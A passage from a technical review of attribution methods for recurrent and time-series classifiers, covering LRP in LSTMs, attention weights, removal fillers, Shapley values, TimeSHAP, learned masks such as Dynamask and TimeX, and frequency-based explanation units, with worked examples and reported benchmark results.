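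Both rules apply to the memory update, $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t$. Suppose that for one entry the kept part $f_t c_{t-1}$ is 0.6, the new part $i_t \tilde c_t$ is 0.2, and the memory's relevance is 0.8. The relevance is split in proportion to the two parts, so the kept part receives 0.6 and the new part 0.2. The gates receive no relevance, so the 0.6 moves back to the old memory $c_{t-1}$, and the 0.2 moves to the candidate $\tilde c_t$ and from there to the measurements $x_t$ and the previous hidden state.

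Going back one more step, suppose the forget gate was 0.75. The old memory was then 0.8, because 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. If 0.3 of this 0.8 was added at step $t-1$, that part receives 0.3/0.8 of the relevance of 0.6, or 0.225, which equals 0.3 multiplied by the forget gate. Arras and colleagues extend this calculation over many steps for a simplified LSTM in which the candidate depends only on the current measurements. The relevance of each step contains the product of all later forget gates, so LRP also favours recent steps unless the gates stay close to 1.

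In that simplified case, however, the fading is accurate. The final memory is the sum of what each step wrote, reduced by the later forget gates, and LRP assigns each step its remaining share. Gradients shrink further because they also include the slope of $\tanh$, which is nearly zero when the memory holds a large value, whereas LRP passes relevance through $\tanh$ unchanged.

*Explainable artificial intelligence for searching frequency characteristics in Parkinson's disease tremor* (2023) probably contains an example of accurate fading. A bidirectional LSTM classified sensor recordings of people drinking, and LRP gave almost all the relevance to the beginning and end. Accuracy stayed roughly constant as long as the researchers kept at least 20 time steps, and fell when they kept fewer. The map seems to have correctly shown that the network ignored most of the movement. A neurologist would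 learn about the classifier's weakness from this result, rather than about tremor.

### Tests of the rules

In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) compared attribution methods on two tasks simple enough that the correct attribution is known. Each series contained random numbers, two of which were in a separate channel. The network had to add these two numbers, or subtract the second from the first, and ignore the rest. They trained 50 LSTMs for each task, each with a single memory cell, and all of them learned it almost perfectly.

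For the subtraction $n_a - n_b$, the relevance of $n_a$ should rise with its value (a correlation of 100%), the relevance of $n_b$ should fall with its value (−100%), and the other steps should get nothing:

| Method | Correlation with $n_a$ | Correlation with $n_b$ | Relevance on the two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, all to the signal | 98.5% | −99.3% | 99.3% |
| Gradient × input | 97.9% | −98.8% | 98.3% |
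| Occlusion (set a step to zero) | 99.0% | −69.0% | 25.4% |
| Contextual decomposition | −25.9% | −50.0% | 49.4% |
| LRP, half to the gate | 7.7% | −28.9% | 42.3% |
| LRP, proportional to gate and signal | 3.1% | −8.4% | 15.0% |

Contextual decomposition divides the LSTM's forward calculation into the part due to a chosen stretch of input and the part due to everything else. Both it and occlusion were almost perfect on addition, which doesn't depend on the order of the numbers, but failed on subtraction. Arras and colleagues suggest that contextual decomposition failed because its linear approximation is poor when gates are close to 0 or 1. Occlusion probably failed because the LSTMs had not been trained on series with one of the two numbers missing. TimeSHAP, which also explains recurrent networks by removing parts of the input, has the same problem.

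The second test used film reviews. Arras and colleagues deleted up to three words per sentence, starting with the most relevant, and measured the loss of accuracy on a scale from 0 for random deletion to 100 for the best form of occlusion. LRP scored 97 when it assigned all relevance to the signal, but between −3 and 15 with the other rules. Contextual decomposition scored 92 and gradient × input 66. So a method can pass the arithmetic test and still be mediocre on real data, and LRP's performance depends heavily on its rule for products.

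Giving no relevance to gates can also hide an input that matters. Arras and colleagues describe a game in which coins count only if the player collects them after finding a moneybag. They trained a modified LSTM to predict the final reward. Finding the moneybag opened an input gate, and the network counted coins from then on. The rule that ignores gates gave the moneybag no relevance, although the reward would have been zero without it. Rules that gave the gate a share of the relevance also assigned some to the moneybag.

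Sensor data could easily contain such a switch. If a network treats vibration as a warning only while a motor is running, the channel that records the motor's state may affect the output only through a gate. An automaton extracted from the network could represent the switch as a change of state, but a relevance map under this rule might assign the channel no relevance.

### Longer series and newer networks

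The arithmetic series had at most 14 steps, and the reviews were single sentences. Tests on longer series show that relevance can also build up at the wrong time step. *Fact or Artifact?* (2023) applied LRP to echo state networks, whose recurrent weights are random and fixed. Over 100 steps, the relevance decayed exponentially, at a speed set by the leak rate, which governs how quickly new input replaces the old state. At leak rates of 0.1 and 0.2, only the last half of the series counted. Any relevance left at the first step went to the first input, which could then look far more important than it was.

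In *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) reported an even clearer failure. They trained a small ungated recurrent network on 100-step series in which only step 80 determined the class, and it classified every series correctly. With an LRP rule that did not keep the total constant, relevance exploded towards the early steps. When they rescaled the relevance to keep its total the same at every step, step 80 stood out clearly. Adding up the relevance at each step shows whether the total is conserved, which is worth checking before reading a map.

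Recent state-space models can also have a bias towards the beginning. *READ* (2026) tested attribution methods on state-space models for video, using three datasets and three network sizes. The existing methods favoured the first frame in all nine combinations. The paper's new method, which takes its evidence directly from the state updates, did not favour it on two of the datasets. These results come from video, but they suggest that attributions for recurrent models don't always favour the end.

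LRP is still used to explain recurrent networks on clinical and sensor data. *FIR-LSTM* (2025) propagates relevance back through an LSTM to show which variables and periods raised the predicted risk of drug withdrawal symptoms for a child in intensive care. *Wearable Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2025) plots relevance over each sensor axis for sit-ups, walking and stair climbing, and compares an LSTM with two other kinds of network. Such maps can show that networks differ, but showing that any of the maps is accurate requires a separate test.

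Papers may also use the same method name for different calculations. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025) describes its explanations as LRP, but treats a full backward pass through the LSTM as beyond its scope. It divides each hidden unit's relevance among the inputs by the size of their weights alone, ignoring the values of the measurements, the gates and the old memory. The proportions would therefore be the same for a healthy machine and a failing one.

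### Attention weights as explanations

Some recurrent networks include an attention layer. Instead of using only the last hidden state, such a network computes a weight $\alpha_t$ for each step and classifies the weighted sum $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. Each weight applies to a hidden state, which summarises everything up to step $t$ and, in a bidirectional network, everything after it as well. A large $\alpha_t$ therefore does not necessarily mean that the measurements at step $t$ were important, even though the weights seem to provide an explanation without extra computation.

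Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this reading on text. In bidirectional LSTMs, the average rank correlation between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes. In networks that processed each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84, which suggests that mixing words in the hidden states weakens the correlation. They also often found very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative film review, they moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the score stayed at 0.01.

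Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlations but reject the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text and left the rest of the network unchanged. No trained network had produced those weights. Attention was also barely needed for some of the datasets. On one set of news articles, giving all words equal weight lowered the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, only from 0.964 to 0.960.

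Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete networks to give similar predictions with different attention. To test whether the attention weights held useful information, they fed the weights to a simple model that looked at one word at a time. When detecting diabetes from hospital notes, this model had an F1 score of 0.753 with the original LSTM's weights, 0.503 with the alternative weights and 0.404 with equal weights. For anaemia, however, the alternative weights did as well as the original ones. They concluded that attention can provide one plausible explanation but not the only one, which is a weaker claim than most readers of an attention map would assume. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why researchers who want to know which inputs mattered use attention at all when saliency methods exist.

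Later work on clinical data supports combining the two. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six attribution methods on hospital records, using a recurrent network, the same network with an added attention layer, and a transformer. Attention weighted by gradients did better than integrated gradients in four of six comparisons and took about a fifteenth of the time. Integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a filler to the actual series, beat random attributions in all nine comparisons and also works on models without attention.

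Fan and colleagues suggest adding attention layers to recurrent networks because, they say, this does not reduce performance. Their results support this on two of three tasks, but on the third, predicting a dangerous complication of diabetes, the F1 score fell from 0.168 to 0.057. As with input-cell attention, the added layer can explain only the modified network, not the original one.

Unweighted attention did poorly in a test on simulated jet-engine sensors. In *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict how many flight cycles an engine had left, a regression task rather than classification. When they set the top-ranked 20% of values to zero, the LSTM's prediction moved by about 36 cycles with integrated gradients and 35 with occlusion, while a transformer's prediction moved by only 13 with attention. The different network may explain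 part of that gap, and the attention map could select only time steps, not sensors. The series were also just 30 steps long, so forget gates near 0.99 would have caused only slight fading.

The maps from integrated gradients and occlusion hardly changed when the researchers added a little noise to the sensor values, with rank correlations of about 0.98. But when they trained a second LSTM from a different random start, the correlation between the two networks' maps was only 0.63 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. A maintenance engineer could therefore see different sensors highlighted for the same engine after a routine retraining, even if the data and network design stayed the same.

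## Attribution by removing parts of a series

Removal methods replace part of a series, run the classifier again and record how much the class score changes. Many of them need only the classifier's outputs, so fading gradients in an LSTM do not affect them. A relevance map may miss an input that affects the score only through a gate, such as the motor's state in the vibration example, but removal methods can detect it. The difficulty is choosing what to replace the removed part with.

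### Why a signal has no "off" value

Most trained classifiers expect a fixed number of channels and time steps. A recurrent network may accept a shorter series, but cutting a heartbeat out of an ECG would push its neighbours together and change the rhythm. Removal therefore means overwriting. Let $M$ be a mask, a table of the same size as the series $X$, with 1 for each measurement to keep and 0 for each one to remove. With a filler $B$, the altered series is

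$$X_M = M \odot X + (1-M) \odot B.$$

Occlusion, the simplest removal method, overwrites one part of the series at a time and uses the drop in the class score, $f_c(X) - f_c(X_M)$, as that part's attribution. If an ECG scores 0.90 for "abnormal" and 0.40 after filler values replace the fourth beat, that beat's attribution is 0.50. The attribution is relative to the filler, so different filler values can change it.

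Zero is the usual replacement value, but it rarely means "no information". A flat line in place of one heartbeat looks like a pause, which can itself be a sign of disease. If a misshapen beat caused a high score for "abnormal", the score might therefore stay high after the beat is removed, and the beat would get almost no attribution. Zero on all three axes of an accelerometer means free fall. In a standardised series, zero is the average value.

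The choice of filler matters even when zero has a clear physical meaning. *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements* (2026) used integrated gradients to explain a network that classified readings from pressure sensors on an airfoil. It tried three fillers: zero, which stood for air at ambient pressure with no load; each channel's average; and each channel's fluctuations around that average. Integrated gradients gives credit only for differences between the series and the filler, so only the fluctuations can receive credit when the filler is the average, and only the average pressure level can when the filler is the fluctuations.

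### Fillers compared

| Filler | What replaces a heartbeat | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A flat line at zero | Can look like a pause, with jumps at the edges |
| Mean | A flat line at the channel's average | Same as zero, unless the average level is informative |
| Noise | Random values with a similar mean and spread | Adds a ripple that no heart produces |
| Blur or moving average | A smoothed version of the same beat | Leaves slow trends and steady levels in place |
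| Matched surrogate | The same stretch of another real recording | May not fit the beats on either side |
| Generated | Values that a trained network considers plausible given the rest | May put back the information it should remove |

A network can respond to jumps at the edges of a removed segment as if they were part of the signal. *ShapeX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) avoids these jumps by replacing the segment with a straight line between its end points. However, a straight line in place of a heartbeat still looks like a missing beat.

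A matched surrogate fills the removed part with values from a real series. Doddaiah, Parvatharaju and colleagues (2022), in *Class-Specific Explainability for Deep Time Series Classifiers*, sort the available series into clusters, then take one filler from the cluster nearest to the series being explained and another from the cluster farthest away. Using both fillers helps separate evidence against a class from evidence for it. The combined series might still not look like a real one. If the two recordings have different heart rates, for example, the splice could contain half a beat.

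Generated fillers are meant to be on-manifold, which means the completed series should resemble one that could occur in the real data. In *Explaining time series classifiers through meaningful perturbation and optimisation*, Meng, Wagner and Triguero (2023) hid random stretches of training series and trained a transformer to fill them in. They trained a second network to tell completed series from real ones, which pushed the transformer towards realistic values. They then replaced 20% or 50% of the measurements in test series and checked whether an LSTM still predicted the right class. Accuracy was higher with generated values than with zeros or noise on every dataset except InsectWingbeat. About 57% of that dataset was missing, and the researchers had filled the gaps with zeros before training, so the LSTM had been trained on series containing many zeros.

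Meng and colleagues take the higher accuracy as evidence that generated values stay closer to the training data. Accuracy could also be higher because the generator restored the evidence for the class. If every beat in an ECG has the same abnormal shape, a good generator given the other beats will replace a missing beat with another abnormal one. The score hardly changes, so each beat gets almost no attribution, even though the network may rely only on the beats' shape. Replacing a part with generated values measures what it adds to the rest of the series, whereas replacing it with a flat line measures the loss of the part together with the network's response to the gap. The generator in Menadjiev and colleagues' GRAIL involves the same choice.

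More realistic fillers do not reliably improve attributions. Meng and colleagues ran LIME with zeros and with generated values, and counted how many top-ranked measurements they had to replace before the class changed. Generated values reduced this number on 11 of 20 datasets and increased it on the other nine. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) found mostly small differences between zero and average fillers, and the average was better in the few cases where the gap was large. Drawing fillers from random training series was marginally better still but required much more computation.

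Individual explanations can differ even when average performance is similar. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) explained one test series from each of four datasets ten times, changing only the set of series that supplied the fillers. The maps from KernelSHAP, a widely used method, varied most, and the stability of TimeSHAP depended on the dataset. A filler can also resemble one class more than another, a problem that *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) investigates with constant fillers from −2 to 2. The review in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) reports that earlier comparisons, many of them on images, found zero to be an unreliable filler but did not identify one that works best everywhere.

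### Shapley values

Occlusion also fails, whatever filler is used, when two abnormal beats are each enough to produce the score. Removing either one alone leaves the score unchanged, so both get an attribution of zero. Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a game, address this by removing parts in all possible combinations.

The parts of the series are the players. The value $v(S)$ of a group $S$ is the class score when the series keeps the parts in $S$ and a filler replaces all the others. A player's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all orders in which the $n$ players can join:

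$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

$P$ is the set of all players. The bracket is the change in the score when player $i$ joins group $S$, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order.

Take a series with two segments, A and B, and these scores:

| Filler | Neither kept | A only | B only | Both kept | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
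|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First filler | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Second filler | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

With the first filler, A adds 0.30 if it comes first (0.40 − 0.10) and 0.70 if it comes second (0.90 − 0.20), so its Shapley value is the average, 0.50. B adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.30. The two values add up to 0.80, the difference between the full series and the filler alone. Together, the segments add 0.40 more than the sum of what each adds alone, and the Shapley values divide this extra amount equally between them.

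With the second filler, A adds 0.10 and B adds 0.30 in either order. B now ranks above A, although the classifier and its score of 0.90 have not changed. The second filler alone scores 0.50, so it supplies much of the evidence that A supplied before and leaves only 0.40 to divide between A and B.

Both rankings are correct, each for the filler used to produce it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show the same effect with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If the filler is (0, 0), each input gets half the credit, but if it is (1, 0), the second input gets all of it because only that input differs from the filler. They conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions and that researchers should report the filler along with the result.

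The mathematics behind Shapley values does not help with the choice of filler. Shapley proved that his formula is the only one with four properties: the values add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal values, a player that never changes the score gets zero, and the values for a sum of games are the sums of the values for each game. All four properties assume that $v$ is already fixed, and the filler is part of $v$. Sarpong and Commey distinguish fillers drawn independently of the remaining parts from fillers that must be consistent with them, such as generated ones. The two kinds give the same Shapley values in general only if the inputs are independent of one another, which neighbouring measurements in a time series almost never are.

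Exact values also require running the classifier once for each of the $2^n$ groups. Twenty segments need about a million runs, and exact values for the 12,000 individual measurements of a ten-second ECG are infeasible to compute. KernelSHAP runs the classifier on only a sample of the groups and estimates the values by fitting a weighted linear model to the scores. Huang and colleagues use a few segments as players and consider only groups of connected segments, so the computation needed for each value grows in proportion to the number of segments. They tested their method on more than 100 univariate datasets and report that its explanations were more accurate than those of the methods they compared it with.

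### TimeSHAP

A recurrent network in live use often receives one event at a time and keeps its hidden state between events. A bank's fraud detector, for instance, updates its state after each login or payment. If an explainer changes only the newest event, the hidden state still contains the unaltered past, so the newest event gets all the credit. In *TimeSHAP*, Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) considered treating the hidden state as one additional player, but this would give the entire past a single score. They instead altered the whole sequence and reran the network from the start, so that the hidden state changed too.

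TimeSHAP estimates three kinds of attribution, all with KernelSHAP:

- **Feature attributions** overwrite one row of the table, such as the client's age, at every event.
- **Event attributions** overwrite one column, which contains everything about one login or payment.
- **Cell attributions** overwrite single entries, such as the amount of the last payment.

The method replaces each removed value with that feature's average in the training data. This is reasonable for an amount of money, but less so for an event's type, since no real event is partly a login and partly a payment.

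Clients can have hundreds of events, so TimeSHAP first merges the old ones:

1. Split the sequence into the last event and everything before it.
2. Treat the two parts as players and calculate their Shapley values, which takes only four groups.
3. If the value of the older part is below a chosen tolerance, merge all its events into one player. Otherwise, move the newest event of the older part into the recent part and repeat step 2.
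4. Estimate a value for each recent event and one for the merged group.

The number of splits to test grows only linearly with the sequence length $l$. Merging $i$ events reduces the number of groups for step 4 from $2^l$ to roughly $2^{l-i}$. In one example with 47 events, TimeSHAP merged the oldest 36, which left 12 players and reduced the number of groups from about 141 trillion to 4,096.

The merging rule depends only on the combined value of the old events. If one old event raised the score by 0.2 and another lowered it by 0.2, their total would be zero, and TimeSHAP would merge them even though both mattered.

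To further reduce the computation for cell attributions, TimeSHAP gives separate scores only to cells that belong to both an important event and an important feature, and groups the rest. In an example with 60 events and 10 features, selecting two important events and three important features leaves 13 players instead of 600.

### A fraud detector explained with TimeSHAP

Bento and colleagues applied TimeSHAP to a network that detects account takeovers, in which a fraudster gains access to someone's bank account. The network contains a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. The data had about 20 million events, and the network caught 79.9% of the fraud in the test data with a false positive rate of 0.89%.

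They report that merging shortened the sequences to 10% of their original length, but this figure is for the median, which fell from 138.5 events to 14. The average fell only to 18% of its original value, from 182.1 events to 32.9, and the longest sequence still had 1,130 events. After merging, 58.3% of the sequences were short enough to compute exact values within their budget of 32,000 groups, up from 10%. Repeated runs also agreed more closely, but the standard deviation between runs was still 0.98 times the mean, so a fraud analyst who explained the same alert twice could get noticeably different numbers.

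On average, the last event accounted for 41% of the score and earlier events for 59%. An explainer that altered only the last event would have attributed the whole score to it. In one sequence with a score of 0.84, the last transaction contributed only 0.001. A change of account settings four events earlier contributed the most, 0.48, and was followed by a login and a transaction. Fraud analysts know this pattern from stolen accounts, so the explanation gave them something to check.

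The client's age was among the features with the highest attributions, at 0.09 on average. A later bias audit found more false positives among older clients. The attribution was a useful warning, but it could not have shown the bias by itself. Older people are more often victims of fraud, so a network could give weight to age without making more mistakes about them. Only comparing error rates between age groups can show whether it makes more mistakes about older clients.

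Two features had zero attribution in every sequence, and Bento and colleagues discovered that these features never changed value. Replacing them with their averages therefore left the input unchanged. This helped to find useless columns in the data, but the attribution would also be zero if the network did respond to these features.

### Learned masks

Shapley methods test many combinations of parts, while mask methods search for a single good combination, usually by following the classifier's gradients. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023) describes two versions of this search. In the deletion game, the search removes as little as possible while lowering the score as much as possible. In the preservation game, it keeps as little as possible while leaving the prediction nearly unchanged.

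Dynamask, the method of Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, plays the preservation game. Each measurement gets a mask value between 0 and 1, which is also its attribution. At 1 the measurement stays as it is, and at 0 a filler replaces it completely. The filler is a blur or a moving average of the same channel. For a new series, Dynamask starts a new search for the mask that minimises

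$$\mathcal{L}_e(M) + \lambda_a \mathcal{L}_a(M) + \lambda_c \mathcal{L}_c(M).$$

For a classifier, the error term $\mathcal{L}_e$ is the cross-entropy between the original and new class probabilities. It rises as the new prediction moves away from the original.

The area term $\mathcal{L}_a$ makes the mask select a chosen fraction $a$ of the measurements. It sorts all the mask values and compares them with a list of zeros followed by ones. For a ten-second ECG and $a = 0.1$, the list has 10,800 zeros and 1,200 ones. The comparison also pushes the mask values towards 0 or 1, which makes the map easier to read.

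The jump term $\mathcal{L}_c$ adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values within each channel, so that the mask selects connected stretches instead of scattered points. The weights $\lambda_a$ and $\lambda_c$ set the strength of the two penalties. Users can also increase $a$ until the error drops below a threshold. Crabbé and van der Schaar call the result an extremal mask.

One test of Dynamask used artificial series with three channels, where a hidden state determined which one of two channels affected the label at each step, so a third of the measurements mattered. Dynamask marked 32% of the measurements as important, while integrated gradients marked 87%. Dynamask had a much higher precision score (0.88 against 0.56). Its recall score was lower (0.70 against 0.78) because integrated gradients marked most of the measurements and so missed fewer important ones. The two methods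 were close on a combined measure, the area under the ROC curve (0.93 for Dynamask against 0.91).

The test on hospital records used a GRU that predicted deaths in intensive care from 48 hours of data. Replacing readings with their averages over time changed the predictions more when Dynamask had selected the readings than when other methods had. But Dynamask also fills in a kind of average when it selects readings, which may have helped it. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that, in tests of this kind on images, filling with zeros favours different attribution methods from filling with noise.

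A moving average cannot remove a steady level. If a patient's blood pressure is dangerously high for the full 48 hours, its moving average is just as high, so Dynamask could set the mask to 0 for the entire channel without changing the prediction. The map would then show blood pressure as irrelevant. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) also notes that local blurs limit how well Dynamask can handle the long-range patterns common in clinical data. It contrasts Dynamask with ExtremalMask, which learns the mask together with a network that produces the filler from the whole series.

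Learned masks can also differ from run to run. Doddaiah and colleagues describe maps for the same series that vary greatly when the search starts from different values. Their own method stores good masks during the search to make the result more consistent.

### TimeX and TimeX++

Simple fillers such as zeros or blurs can produce series unlike those the classifier was trained on. *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency* (Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2023) introduced TimeX, which avoids this by giving the altered series to a surrogate model. The surrogate starts as a copy of the trained classifier's encoder, the part that turns a series into a list of numbers, and then learns to work with masked series.

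Another network produces the masks by giving each measurement a probability of being kept, which serves as the attribution. Penalties encourage small, connected masks, much as in Dynamask. TimeX then rounds the masks to 0 or 1, because partly masking a measurement can change the shape of a signal. For example, if a mask halves a peak of 10 to 5 and leaves a value of 3 unchanged, the peak is still the highest point, even though its mask value is lower.

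The surrogate has to preserve the pattern of similarities between series. Let $z_i$ be the original encoder's output for series $i$, and $z^E_i$ the surrogate's output for the masked version. For $n$ series, TimeX minimises

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(D(z_i,z_j) - D(z^E_i,z^E_j)\right)^2,$$

where $D$ measures how similar two outputs are. If the original encoder represents two ECGs as nearly alike, the surrogate should do the same for their masked versions. A second term applies the same idea to the class predictions. Both are necessary: on ECG data, the similarity term alone reached an accuracy of 0.162, the prediction term alone 0.370, and the two together 0.472.

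These numbers are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 means that the map ranks all the relevant measurements first. Queen and colleagues compared several methods on four artificial datasets and one of ECGs:

| Dataset | Integrated gradients | Dynamask | TimeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | 0.752 | 0.220 | 0.832 |
| SeqComb-UV | 0.576 | 0.442 | 0.712 |
| SeqComb-MV | 0.330 | 0.314 | 0.688 |
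| LowVar | 0.869 | 0.139 | 0.867 |
| ECG | 0.418 | 0.328 | 0.472 |

TimeX was clearly better on four datasets and tied with integrated gradients on LowVar. Dynamask did worse than integrated gradients on all five, the reverse of the result in its own paper. It scored lowest on LowVar, where the signal lies in stretches of low variance. Dynamask's filler is a blur, which also lowers variance, so it may have looked like the signal it was supposed to remove. The main tests used transformers, but Queen and colleagues report that TimeX also leads on LSTMs and convolutional networks.

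The ECG test scores a map by how well it highlights the QRS complex, because cardiologists can recognise the arrhythmias there. This assumes that the classifier relies on the same part of the signal. If it relied partly on the P-wave, an accurate map would lose points.

TimeX's map also explains the surrogate rather than the original classifier. The similarity term makes the two behave alike, but the surrogate has had further training on masked series and may use different measurements to reach the same outputs. This is a milder form of the problem with adding attention to an LSTM, because the hospital can keep its classifier.

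TimeX++, the direct successor, uses the original classifier again. In the 2026 version, described in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one network selects the important measurements, another generates a complete series around them, and the original classifier scores that series. Training rewards masks that are small and connected, predictions that stay the same, and generated series that resemble the real data. Given a different target class, the same system produces counterfactuals, with a further penalty on changes outside the mask. Zheng and colleagues report that TimeX++ consistently outperforms competing methods on artificial and real data, for both attributions and counterfactuals. This makes it the strongest candidate among the mask methods of 2025 and 2026.

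The generator in TimeX++ learns both to produce realistic values and to keep the classifier's prediction unchanged. It could keep the prediction unchanged by adding evidence for the predicted class outside the mask, which would make a poor mask look sufficient. Requiring the series to look realistic does not prevent this, since real series of that class contain such evidence too. Meng and colleagues' generator does not have this weakness because they trained it only to produce realistic values.

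*Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns masks over the frequencies present at each moment, because a mask over time steps cannot remove a single frequency. The method gave precise explanations on artificial data, but on two real datasets no method scored best on every measure.

Hospital records pose a more basic problem, because they contain a blood pressure reading every few minutes but perhaps one blood test a day. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) points out that TimeX, TimeX++ and ExtremalMask were designed for dense, regularly sampled series. Researchers may have to fill the gaps between blood tests before using these methods, and an attribution can then fall on a value that nobody measured.

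## Segments, shapes, frequencies and concepts as units of explanation

A removal method needs a list of parts to remove and a filler to replace them. The parts can be slices of time, frequency bands, recurring shapes or named features such as the height of a spike. An explanation can include only the parts on the list, so the choice of parts limits what a reader can learn from it.

### From units to measurements

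A classifier accepts only measurements. To explain it in other units, a researcher has to define how removing a unit changes the measurements. Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues (2020), in *timeXplain*, call this definition a mapping. For a univariate series $X$ with $T$ time steps and $d$ units, it is a function

$$h_X:\{0,1\}^{d}\to\mathbb{R}^{T}.$$

Its input is a list with 1 for each unit to keep and 0 for each unit to remove, and its output is an altered series. A list of ones has to return the original. KernelSHAP can then estimate a Shapley value for each unit. timeXplain offers three mappings:

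| Mapping | Units | How it removes a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Time slices | Stretches of nearly equal length | Overwrites the stretch with a filler |
| Frequency bands | Ranges of frequencies, narrower at the low end | Filters the band out, or swaps in the same band from another series |
| Statistics | The mean and the standard deviation | Shifts or rescales the whole series to a replacement value |

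The same classifier and series can produce a different explanation under each mapping. Suppose a classifier calls a machine faulty whenever the standard deviation of its vibration is high. With time slices, every stretch of strong vibration gets a share of the score. With frequency bands, most of the score goes to the band with most of the vibration's energy. With the statistics mapping, all of it goes to the standard deviation. Each set of attributions correctly describes the effect of removing the units it scores, but only the last would show an engineer how the classifier works.

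Mujkanovic and colleagues warn about a mismatch between the features a classifier uses and the units an explainer removes. If the classifier responds to frequencies but the explainer removes time slices, deleting a spike also weakens some frequencies, so the score drops and the explainer wrongly marks the spike itself as important. The user can't see this mistake in the result, so they need to know beforehand what kind of feature the classifier uses. But people usually want a post-hoc explanation because they don't know this.

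Their comparison of eight classifiers shows that the mapping can strongly affect how similar the explanations for different classifiers look. They explained five series from each of 33 datasets and measured how strongly the classifiers' attributions correlated. An elastic ensemble, which compares whole series by distance, and RISE, which uses only frequency features, showed no notable similarity with time slices. With frequency bands, their median correlation was 0.82. Correlations between most classifiers were higher with frequency bands, and Mujkanovic and colleagues suspect that low frequencies contain most of the useful information in these datasets. If so, the agreement reflects the data more than any similarity in how the classifiers work.

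### Two sine waves

Some differences between classes are almost impossible to express in time steps. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, use a classifier that has to tell slow waves from fast ones. Each series is a sine wave,

$$x(t)=\cos(2\pi\xi t+\varphi),$$

with a frequency $\xi$ of around 1 Hz in one class and around 4 Hz in the other.

If the phase $\varphi$ is random, each wave starts at a random point in its cycle. At any fixed moment $t$, the wave is then equally likely to be at any point in its cycle, whatever its frequency. The value at $t$ therefore has exactly the same distribution in both classes, and no single time step helps to separate them. The information lies in how values relate to each other. Averaged over all phases, the product of two values that lie $\Delta$ seconds apart is

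$$\tfrac12\cos(2\pi\xi\Delta).$$

For values an eighth of a second apart, this is 0.35 at 1 Hz and −0.5 at 4 Hz.

Kechris and colleagues built the classifier by hand so that they would know how it worked. One convolutional filter lets through frequencies below 2.5 Hz, and the other lets through those above. The network sets negative values in each filter's response to zero and averages over all time steps, including the zeros. If a sine wave has amplitude $a$ and the filter multiplies that amplitude by $b$, the average is $ab/\pi$.

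Integrated gradients over time steps highlighted points at regular intervals along the whole series. A viewer could work out the frequency by counting these points, but could just as easily count the waves in the original series. Integrated gradients over frequencies gave a single bar, at 1 Hz for the slow wave and 4 Hz for the fast one.

The single bar is easy to read but is weak evidence that the method can detect what a network uses. A pure sine wave differs from the zero filler at only one frequency, so integrated gradients gives that frequency the entire score for any network, even one that counts peaks, and the network affects only the bar's height.

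Frequency is a latent feature, a property that affects every measurement but can't be seen in any single one. *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series Data* (Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi, 2023) tested integrated gradients, DeepLift, KernelSHAP and LIME on artificial series. A longer study, *What about the Latent Space?* (2023), extended the tests to six classifiers and ten experiments. The class depended on a short shape in four experiments and on a wave's frequency, phase or amplitude in the other six, two for each property. The saliency maps were not interpretable when the class depended on a latent feature.

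All six classifiers were between 91% and 97% accurate on frequency, so poor classification does not explain the failure there. The phase experiments are harder to interpret for the ordinary LSTM because it was right only 52% of the time, which left little for its map to show.

*What about the Latent Space?* recommends comparing maps from several kinds of attribution method. If the maps highlight one stretch of the series, the classifier probably relies on a shape. If they make no sense, the paper recommends counterfactuals, which showed differences in amplitude and phase in its examples. It also suggests calculating the suspected feature and training the classifier on that, but this replaces the model instead of explaining it.

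### Where the boundaries fall

Many sensor signals contain local events, and segments are a natural unit for explaining them. Segments of equal length are the easiest to define, but Huang and colleagues point out that they can split a meaningful pattern or merge unrelated ones.

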